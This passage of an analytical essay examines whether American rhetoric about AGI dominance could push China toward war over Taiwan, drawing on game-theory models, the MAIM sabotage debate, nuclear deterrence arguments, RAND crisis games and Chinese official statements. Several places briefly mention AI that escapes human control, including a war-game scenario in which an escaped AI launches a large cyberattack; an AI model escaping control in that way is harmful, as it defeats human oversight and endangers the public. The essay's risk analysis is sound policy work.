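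American talk about AGI could give Beijing a reason to care that its hold over the chip supply is weakening. A leader who saw AI as one useful technology among many would be very unlikely to start a war to delay it by a few years. The talk did not create the closing window, since TSMC would be building in Arizona anyway.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see serious dangers in a race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem resilient, partly to deter conflict. Chip plants outside Taiwan would help with that once they were running, but until then every announcement of a new plant is also a sign to Beijing that it has less time.

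The political calendar adds to the pressure. Xi's reported deadline for military readiness is 2027, and the Communist Party holds its 21st Congress late that year. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the congress may be Xi's last as leader, and so could look like a final chance to settle the Taiwan question on his own terms. In 2028 Taiwan's voters could re-elect a president whom Beijing calls a "peace destroyer", while Americans are busy with their own election. Technology executives predict AGI in roughly the same years, so if China did attack then, it would be hard to tell whether AI had played any part.

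Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also give good reasons to doubt that Xi would take the risk soon. China has high youth unemployment, a troubled property market and nervous investors. Its army has little combat experience, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about its readiness. Beijing may also be betting that the excitement about AGI is overblown. It has concentrated on applying AI in fields such as robotics, and Chinese researchers are trying routes to advanced AI that don't rely on large language models, including "brain-inspired" ones.

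Attacking Taiwan would decisively slow American progress towards AGI only if AGI were neither very close nor very far off. A blockade or invasion would stop the flow of new chips, but American companies would keep the ones already in their data centres, which might be enough to finish the work if AGI were only months away. If it were fifteen years away, they would have time to build more chip plants elsewhere. To attack for this reason, Chinese leaders would have to be confident that the timing fell in between. They would also have to consider that a war might push Washington into the crash programme they feared.

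### How sure would Beijing have to be?

The case for war depends heavily on how strongly Beijing believes it will lose the AI rivalry, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose permanent defeat in that rivalry would be a loss of 100 for China, and a war over Taiwan would halve the chance of it. Let q be the probability that Chinese leaders give to defeat if they do not fight. They expect to lose 100q without a war, and 50q plus the war's net harm with one. The net harm is the deaths, economic damage and risk of escalation, minus whatever value they place on gaining Taiwan. War lowers their expected loss only if its net harm is less than 50q.

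If the net cost of war is 40, war is worthwhile only when q is above 0.8. If the net cost is 10, the threshold falls to 0.2. Now suppose American speeches raise q from 0.1 to 0.3, so that the expected saving from war rises from 5 to 15. That increase is enough to make war worthwhile if the net cost is 10, but the saving is still far too small if the net cost is 40.

The belief q combines several of the steps described earlier. Chinese leaders have to think that AGI is near and will be decisive, that if so the Americans will build it first, and that if they do China will be unable to catch up. If leaders give all three judgements the same probability, it has to be about 93 per cent for q to be 0.8, but only a little under 60 per cent for q to be 0.2. Speeches and news reports might be enough to persuade them to the lower level, but they would probably want much better evidence before they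 were 93 per cent sure of anything about AGI.

The assumption that war would halve the chance of defeat is also generous to the case for war. If American companies already had so many chips that war cut the chance by only a fifth, war would reduce Beijing's expected loss from defeat by 20q. If war itself brought a net loss of 10, Beijing would be better off fighting only if q were above 0.5. If the net loss were 40, Beijing would be worse off fighting at any value of q.

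American rhetoric is therefore most dangerous when Beijing is already close to using force for other reasons. A hostile election result in Taiwan or doubts about American resolve could make war look less unfavorable to Beijing, and talk of AI dominance could then be enough to make it choose force. This fits Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's view that politics comes first. The danger of the same speech could also change from year to year. The arithmetic may understate the risk because it gives gains and losses equal weight. If Jervis is right that people take bigger risks to avoid losses, the real thresholds are lower.

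The thresholds for war rise if China can reduce the damage from defeat by less drastic means. Suppose espionage could halve that damage, from 100 to 50, whether or not China fought. War would then save only 25q. At a net cost of 10, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, so leaders whose estimate of q had risen to 0.3 because of American speeches would not go to war. At a net cost of 40, no degree of certainty would justify a war.

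Werner thought China might well try to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who has them run it. Private companies might fail to prevent this even with the government's help. Theft would not give China the chips to run a stolen model on the American scale, but it would cost far less than a war and leave China free to try something else later.

Beijing can also apply economic pressure. In 2025 it responded to American technology controls by restricting exports of rare earth metals and magnets, which Western manufacturers depend on. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick saw this as a sign that Beijing was becoming more willing to escalate, but thought its economic leverage might shrink with time. Kot expects that as the American and Chinese technology industries separate, each country will have fewer ways to hurt the other and will put more effort into strengthening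 itself.

### A faster Chinese programme

For China, strengthening itself would mean trying to build AGI sooner. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled this choice for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define AGI as technology that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy and the military.

Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. One of them will build AGI first and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either or both accelerate, both payoffs fall by c, because rushed development makes it more likely that AGI will escape human control, help someone build terrible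 weapons or set off a conflict between great powers.

If both countries are at the baseline pace and one accelerates, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. When the gain is larger than c, accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does. Both countries then accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

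When the harm c is larger than the gain, mutual restraint becomes stable, because neither country benefits from rushing alone. Mutual rushing is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to rush will suffer c anyway, so it may as well rush too and keep an even chance of winning.

Talk of dominance could make restraint harder by making the prize look larger. Let x be 0.3 and the cost of accelerating, c, be 10. If Chinese leaders think that coming first is worth 40 more than coming second, accelerating alone gains them 8, which is less than the cost. If American speeches persuade them that the difference is 100, the gain rises to 20 and exceeds the cost. Even when the prize looks small, a loud American promise to race could end restraint, because each country holds back only as long as it expects the other to.

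Claims that AGI is close have a similar effect. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them builds AGI, with p as the chance that nobody does so in a given round. Let C be what a country earns in a round when both go slowly, and F what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

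With a gain of 20 and a cost of 10, the part in square brackets is 10. If p, the chance that AGI will not arrive in a given round, is 90 per cent, the ordinary benefits of going slowly have to exceed those of rushing by about 1.1, compared with 10 if p is 50 per cent. Someone who tells Beijing that AGI could arrive at any moment is in effect telling it that p is low.

The model can't show when a losing country would turn to force, because neither country in it can sabotage the other or go to war. Conflict enters only as part of the shared cost. The model also assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards, although Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may care more about building the best AI models and China more about spreading their use.

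Even so, under the model, speeding up its own AI programme looks like a more natural Chinese reaction to American talk than attacking Taiwan. That would be much better for Taiwan, at least for a while. But if China sped up and still fell further behind, its leaders would have tried an alternative to force and seen it fail.

### Sabotage

China could instead try to damage the American programme directly. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke this response. Schmidt and Wang were unlikely critics of such a project, since both had earlier pressed Washington to compete harder with China.

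Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue, in Mazarr's summary, that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that if it lost control of the technology, everyone would be in danger. Rival governments would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would act before it happened. They might begin with covert operations to spoil the training of new models and go on to physical attacks on data centres. Every government would know this, so none would dare to make an open bid for a monopoly. The three called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

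MAIM's resemblance to nuclear deterrence is fairly loose. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM governments would disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Within the month, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat was not credible. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious stage of development at which to strike. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and they feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr has since repeated the main points.

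They also doubted that a credible threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country that gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would have lost to the saboteurs, so it might as well continue and hope to finish first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates the danger, with or without MAIM. They suggest intelligence recursion as the stage that should trigger sabotage, and argue that vague threats can work too. American generals have never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They want governments to agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, and on ways to inspect each other's projects, so that an early act of sabotage serves as a warning.

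Their answer is more convincing on motive than on stability. A frightened government could well want to disrupt its rival's AI, but the rival seems less likely to read a crippled data centre as a measured warning, particularly during a crisis over Taiwan.

The dispute matters for Taiwan because RAND's point about the number of targets could make the island a more attractive one. America has many data centres on its own soil, whereas most of the best chips come from one company's plants about a hundred miles from the Chinese coast. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could cut off a rival's supply of top AI hardware for months, perhaps years. If Chinese leaders wanted a long delay and doubted that hackers could achieve it, Taiwan would be the obvious target.

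Delaney gives rough probabilities for a similar chain of events. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, so the chance of both is 42 per cent. He gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down, which makes the whole sequence about 25 per cent likely. These are one researcher's guesses, and they apply only if the United States is on course to build superintelligence alone.

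The 42 per cent covers every kind of sabotage, and force against Taiwan would account for only part of it. Delaney ranks the possible actions by severity, from cyberattacks and covert damage to data centres up to missile strikes and nuclear explosions high above the United States. He thinks China is much less likely to choose the severe ones because it would fear retaliation, and he expects it to begin with hacking and small-scale sabotage. A war over Taiwan would carry many of the same dangers as the severe options, since American forces might defend the island.

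Hendrycks and Khoja likewise treat war as a last resort. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. China has a much stronger programme and more ways to keep up, so it would take longer to reach that point.

The causation could also be reversed, with a war that began over Taiwan's political status becoming a war over AI as well. Delaney notes that attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over the island.

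## Would an American lead in AGI be decisive, and does it matter if Beijing merely believes so?

China's leaders would have little reason to risk a war over American AI unless coming second looked disastrous. Whether it would be disastrous depends largely on nuclear weapons. China has them, and a country that can destroy several of its enemy's cities is hard to dominate, however good the enemy's AI is. Anyone who expects AGI to bring a decisive advantage has to explain how it would overcome China's nuclear deterrent.

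### The case for a decisive advantage

In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd put the sudden appearance of "wonder weapons" first in their list of the dangers AGI might pose, followed by a broader shift in the global balance of power. Researchers at RAND have also urged the American government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" of its own, advice that may be sensible but is unsettling to read in Beijing.

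Nobody can say exactly what a wonder weapon would be, but Karl Mueller sorts the common predictions into four groups in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). AGI might give a country military and cyber power that others can't defend against, or defences that could stop even a large nuclear attack. It might make the economy grow fast enough to change the distribution of power. Or it might let a government manipulate its rivals' political systems.

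Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who worked at the Pentagon under Biden, doubts that AGI will transform war overnight. But he says in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that if AGI were like having 10,000 tireless Einsteins, it could lead to materials that hide aircraft from radar, batteries good enough for energy weapons, or sensors that find submarines. He adds that it is hard to predict which of these would arrive, or when.

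Finding submarines would matter most, because a country relies on them and on mobile launchers to retaliate after a surprise attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the worry that AI could locate and destroy these weapons, or make possible a defence that stops every missile. A country that could do either would no longer have to fear its rival's nuclear weapons.

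Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claim, that the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Like Hendrycks and Khoja, he thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very rapidly.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a country can subdue its rivals in many ways while nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", in which the nuclear balance is gone and rivals are at its mercy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which opposes a race to superintelligence, says that a decisive military advantage would require superintelligence to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

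### What nuclear weapons would still do

James Fearon, the political scientist who described the two kinds of costly signal, thinks AGI is very unlikely to do that. His chapter in the same volume uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so that his argument applies however good the technology gets.

Before nuclear weapons, Fearon argues, a country's safety depended on the size of its armed forces, and so on its population and economy. But a nuclear power can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of America's, and its economy is tiny, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States hasn't managed to coerce it into stopping its weapons programme. By the same reasoning, he argues, a country that grew enormously rich through AGI still couldn't safely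 invade a nuclear power.

AGI could change this only by enabling either a first strike that destroyed the enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. That would take thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Air traffic systems run every day, so people can learn how often they fail, but a disarming strike would happen only once. Fearon doesn't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

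Some invented numbers show how demanding the task is. If a strike needed 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the plan would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. If each step worked 99.99 per cent of the time, a figure the attacker would be guessing at, the plan would succeed 90 per cent of the time, which still leaves a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation.

The defender could also make the attacker's job harder. It could build decoys, keep bombers in the air and move weapons around at random, since not even AGI can predict a coin toss that it has no information about. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to his colleague Andrew Lim. A cyberattack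 would probably disable China's command systems only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. Delaney reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence, and adds that its owner would have to do this before rivals realised what was happening and intervened.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be harder still. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm tracking systems. If missiles no longer worked, a government could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country along drug-trafficking routes, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently partly because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon concedes that AGI might defeat all of this if it could control people's minds, though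 he isn't sure nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems anyone faced.

He concludes that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce another nuclear state. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. If an American government with AGI demanded something China's leaders considered vital, they could answer by raising the nuclear risk, much as they can now.

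Fearon needs to show only that no sensible leader could be confident a first strike would succeed, not that it would fail. His case is weaker for the period when the defender is still catching up. He accepts that AGI could make a first strike somewhat more promising against weapons as they are now deployed, and that China or any other country in that position would respond with costly and possibly dangerous arms racing. He thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely even then, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

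### Turning AGI into power

Short of cancelling out nuclear weapons, AGI could still make the United States much stronger than China. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, looks at how this might happen. It identifies five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and more productive capacity
- more influence over what people around the world see and read
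- new military capabilities
- large-scale accidents in which AI pursues the wrong goals or escapes control
- the political effects that follow from any of this.

AGI could reduce a country's power as well as increase it. An American AGI that escaped control, for example, might hurt the United States first. CNAS mainly argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. Its owner would have to find valuable tasks for it and show that it did them more cheaply than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail.

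As an example of the difficulty, Fearon imagines that AGI has a brilliant idea for a swarm of military drones. People would still have to build the factories and make thousands of production decisions, and then the armed forces would have to learn to use the drones, with different offices wanting different things at every stage. He suspects that whichever country used AGI to overhaul its defence industry would gain the most militarily, and doing so probably depends more on the quality of its government than on the quality of its AI.

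Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but old bureaucracies and budget systems will slow the government down. He thinks China might make those breakthroughs later but adopt the technology faster. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect the two countries to reach major milestones so close together that neither would have time to reshape the world before the other caught up.

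CNAS divides the years ahead into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. But it warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. In that case Chinese leaders might not know which phase they were in, and an announcement from an American company could be the clearest evidence they had.

### Why Taiwan is different

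Fearon thinks AGI could matter more in fights over what he calls marginal territory, meaning land that a nuclear power values but doesn't need for its survival. Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh partly because it was quick to adopt drones, and the first country to use AGI well in battle might make similar gains. One of his examples is a Chinese attack on Taiwan. If China got AGI first, it could use better targeting to disable American forces early in the attack, and those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles.

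If the United States got AGI first, its forces might become harder to disable and better at sinking an invasion fleet. If both countries had it, Fearon guesses that defenders would gain more than attackers, because attackers have to come out into the open and better surveillance makes that more dangerous. Taiwan would therefore be harder for China to invade unless China had the lead.

Beijing's window for taking Taiwan could therefore close even if AGI never threatened China itself. A Chinese leader could accept Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons, believe China itself was safe, and still conclude that an invasion was more likely to succeed now than in ten years. Losing the option to invade would be far less serious than permanent subjugation, so it is a weaker reason to fight. But a leader could fear losing it without believing in wonder weapons, because ordinary American military progress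 could also close the window.

Fearon also gives reasons why AGI might make war over Taiwan less likely. AGI could make it easier for each side to penetrate the other's military networks, so neither could be sure its own systems would work in a war. Landing an army on a defended island is one of the most complicated military operations, and commanders who doubted their equipment would be less willing to attempt it. He also lists Taiwan with Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir as an issue that nuclear powers might care about enough to risk nuclear war.

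### What leaders believe

Nobody can test a disarming first strike, so neither the attacker nor the country under threat can be sure whether it would work. A Chinese general asked whether American AI could find China's submarines would have no experiment to point to, and might feel safer assuming that it could.

Before the recent talk of AGI, RAND (2020), reporting on workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear security, concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can do. Locating every enemy launcher is extremely difficult, but the reward would be so large that governments might try even if this alarmed their rivals.

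Mueller applies this to AGI, which he defines as AI that does a broad range of complex, important tasks better or more efficiently than people and can improve itself. He argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more to stability than its real power or how soon it arrives. If Chinese leaders thought falling too far behind would threaten their state's survival, they might have a strong incentive to attack American AI, whether or not they were right. Mueller finds it plausible that they could feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

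Even then, leaders would have to decide that force was a good idea, and Mueller offers several ways to discourage them. He also thinks Beijing might have no interest in such an attack if it expected to copy American advances and use them better. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently connected the company's abilities with the power of the American state. If Chinese strategists still think this way, they may hear a company's boast about AGI as one from the American government.

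Patell and Guest distinguish three claims that Beijing might doubt: that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten China's survival. American statements bear on all three. Aschenbrenner's essay argues that such an advantage is possible, Anthropic's describes how America could build a lasting lead, and talk of "dominance" prompts listeners to guess what America would do with it. Chinese leaders would have less reason to attack if they doubted any of the three claims, or if they expected an American advantage to be temporary.

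Horowitz thinks those doubts will usually be enough to prevent an attack. He argues that attacking the United States to keep it from reaching AGI would make sense only if AGI were a finish line, if coming second were worthless, and if the attacker knew what to hit and when. Leaders would have to be "almost absolutely certain" that they were finished if their rival reached AGI first. With even a little doubt, they could wait and try to catch up, which would be much safer than attacking a nuclear power. Governments have very rarely started wars out of the blue.

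Horowitz also doubts that China would attack Taiwan for the sake of TSMC, because such a war could kill hundreds of thousands of people and China has other ways to get chips. That is a good answer to the idea that Beijing would invade to use the plants, but less of an answer to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who worry that China would attack to stop the chips from reaching America. Still, his broader judgement that politics will decide whether there is a war over Taiwan is close to theirs.

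Nuclear powers sometimes take terrible risks to avoid a loss. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but it notes that the American government risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were evidently improving itself explosively. Outsiders would have trouble knowing whether this was happening, but they could easily hear an executive claim that it was.

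### How likely is a preventive attack?

The most systematic attempt to answer this comes from two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask what would tempt a government to use force over AGI. Their answer depends on four variables:

- what kind of shift in power the government expects
- how well an attack would work
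- what the attack would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

They use these to compare three scenarios for preventive military action and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the study, finds the same. Patell and Guest place this work at the low end of current estimates and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

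Burdette and Demelash also find that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One plausible reason is that a country that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose and may have better weapons to attack with, while a country that is behind has to act on a forecast. If they are right, an American attack on China's AI programme is more likely than a Chinese attack on America's when the United States is ahead.

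This is some comfort for Taiwan, since the feared chain of events begins with China behind. But Chinese strategists can read the same research, and they might start to worry that the United States would use its lead to stop China from ever catching up, by force if necessary. CNAS recommends that American officials hold an exercise to work out when and how they would act against a Chinese AGI programme. It also recommends talks with China, and an exercise is far short of an attack, but a government that already feared American intentions would notice it.

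The low overall estimate depends on what leaders believe. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, quotes the study's finding that the odds of attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger grows if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Aschenbrenner makes these claims, and Anthropic's account of a compounding lead comes close to some of them.

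According to the newsletter, officials can't prepare for a powerful technology unless someone tells them how powerful it might be, but the more powerful they believe it is, the more reason they have to consider attacking. Mueller advises a country in the lead to avoid "overselling" AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure about it. He admits that the American government has little say in this compared with companies trying to attract investment.

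Sarah Kreps sees more danger in uncertainty than in AGI itself. She argues that the two sides could easily misjudge each other during a long period when neither knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be safer because both would come to expect the same things. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the problem. For Taiwan, openness seems likely to help only if the facts are less frightening than the rumours. If Beijing learned for certain that a lasting American lead was coming, it would have fewer doubts holding it back.

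*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a mathematical game. The game becomes less stable when it includes wonder weapons or lets players strike first. But when Root adds risks that both countries share, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to others, cooperation can become worthwhile. If the Chinese government heard as much about those risks as about American dominance, it might therefore draw different conclusions.

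### How players behave when a rival seems ahead

Nobody has seen a government respond to a rival's AGI, so researchers have used role-playing games to explore how one might. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these "Day After" games. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), a report on one of the scenarios, describes the format. Between 10 and 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. They usually play senior American officials, who respond to a crisis over two turns and recommend a course of action to the president.

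The scenario closest to the fears about Taiwan reverses the roles of the United States and China. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game called "Two Moonshots". The players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for government support.

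Players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views on this also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to slow China's programme or speed up America's, while those more worried about AI safety were willing to trade some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

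The players had received the same intelligence reports, so the facts alone can't explain why they disagreed. This fits Mueller's argument about belief. But RAND did not assign beliefs at random, and people who were already hawkish about China may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. So the games can't show that changing people's minds about AGI would change their recommendations.

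The players were also advising an American president, and nobody played the Chinese leadership. Officials in Beijing have different institutions and a different history with Taiwan, and would have far longer than two hours to think. RAND designed the games to find out what information and plans a government would need, not to estimate how often people would choose war.

Another RAND scenario, which Smith and colleagues ran four times, shows how much can depend on a quick judgement about who is to blame. The players faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin and favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI that had escaped control. They didn't learn that it was the AI until the second turn. A real government that had spent years hearing about a race with a rival might suspect that rival first.

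Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game called Intelligence Rising, in which four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies for four to five hours. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force against the leader. This resembles what people fear over Taiwan, but the players know that nobody will die if they attack, and a team losing a board game has little reason not to gamble.

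## How have Chinese officials and analysts answered the talk of dominance?

Chinese officials, scholars and commentators have publicly answered American claims about AI. Their answers are better evidence of how Beijing would see an American lead than crisis games in which Americans guess at its view, although some answers are much more informative than others. Xi Jinping would decide whether to use force against Taiwan, and few of the people who write about AI in China know what he thinks. Statements by people closer to Xi matter more, but those people also choose their words more carefully.

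### Xi and his ministries

Xi's public remarks on AI are fairly general. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide the technology, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. To officials at home he has sounded more competitive. Yu (2026), the head of a state research institute, wrote in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (roughly, "Accurately Grasping the Frontier and Competitive Landscape of AI") that Xi had twice led Politburo study sessions on AI and had called its development a strategic question that bears on whether China can seize the opportunities of a new industrial revolution.

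So Xi thinks China would lose a great deal by falling behind, but that doesn't mean he believes an American company is about to build something that will leave China helpless. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, thinks Xi has a "messianic" belief that AI can fix all of China's problems. But in her introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by Di, a Beijing professor, she writes that the leadership has so far preferred putting AI to practical use over chasing superintelligence.

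The foreign ministry has replied to American claims more directly, usually when a journalist asked about them. When asked about the global AI race in June 2026, spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not belong to the major countries, still less be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). State media presented her remarks as a rebuke to foreign journalists more than to Washington, and Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) described them as an answer to Western media "hype".

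In August, spokesperson Lin Jian made a more specific complaint about a reported US plan to bar countries in its AI partnership from joining rival groups. He said that every country had the right to choose its partners and that he hoped everyone would abandon zero-sum thinking, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Lin was objecting to the commercial kind of dominance that David Sacks had in mind. Losing customers and partners would hurt China, but it would not threaten the state's survival.

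Guo Jiakun, another spokesperson, gave the sharpest reply on 14 September, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of sound global rules (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). Over the previous weekend, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called on AI companies to slow down their most advanced work, and Amodei had argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security.

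Twelve days later the ministry was much gentler. Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence", a term that might have alarmed a nervous rival, but the ministry said it respected the change and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Xi had just made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed that same day to set up a formal dialogue on AI. The ministry's tone seems to depend at least as much on the state of relations as on what the Americans say.

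Spokespeople deliver an agreed position. Mao in June and Guo in September both wanted AI "for good and for all", which suggests they were working from the same script. Their answers show what Beijing wants foreigners to hear, but not whether the leadership is frightened, because a relaxed leadership could have approved the same words.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is probably a better guide to what worries the leadership. His ministry would be among the first to tell Xi about a breakthrough in an American lab. On 13 September he published an essay describing six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime, as Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that he wanted the government to quickly set up a system for preventing such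 risks.

*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, by the translator David Cowhig, summarises the Ministry of State Security's warnings that foreigners could use AI to spy on China and that people could use it to make weapons. The ministry also warns that networks of AI accounts could produce convincing, human-sounding messages so cheaply that they would endanger the Party's ideology and its hold on power. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart.

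This fear differs from the one behind most American arguments about a decisive advantage, but the two could overlap. RAND's Karl Mueller listed manipulating a rival's politics among the things AGI might make possible. A Party leader who fears unrest could worry about that without believing in wonder weapons or disarming strikes. The obvious defence, though, is tighter control of information at home, which a war over Taiwan would do little to provide.

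### What the Party tells its own officials

Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, is written for Party members, so its writers have less need to reassure foreigners. Its editors are unlikely to print something the leadership has rejected. An article there shows that officials can safely hold the view it presents, but not that Xi holds it.

Two Qiushi articles from the spring of 2026 had a confident tone. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, placed China in the first tier of AI countries and at a "critical window". They were writing about industry, so the phrase doesn't show that Beijing sees a closing window over Taiwan. Officials in many countries use such language when they want a programme to move faster.

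Yu Xiaohui, who runs the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, gave a reason for the confidence in an article published in May. According to the academy's monitoring, developers of the best models now replace them every few weeks instead of every few months. Yu thought China's leading companies and research teams could often catch up on key technologies, or even move ahead, within one or two of these cycles. He accepted that spending more on computing power still improved models, but said each increase brought a smaller improvement. He argued that this made efficient engineering more important, and cited the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which had matched top models at low cost.

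Yu also wrote that AI was moving from "passive training" towards "self-evolution", which is close to the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and Khoja fear would leave the slower country behind for good. Yu thought the faster pace helped the country that was behind. He may be right about the progress he had seen so far, in which Chinese labs could study each new American method soon after it appeared. It is less clear that they could do so if the most important improvements happened inside a rival's data centres and nobody published them.

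Yu also has reasons to sound optimistic, since he heads a state institute and it would be awkward for him to write in a Party journal that American chip controls were working. His article is therefore fairly good evidence of the official view but weaker evidence of what Xi's advisers tell him in private.

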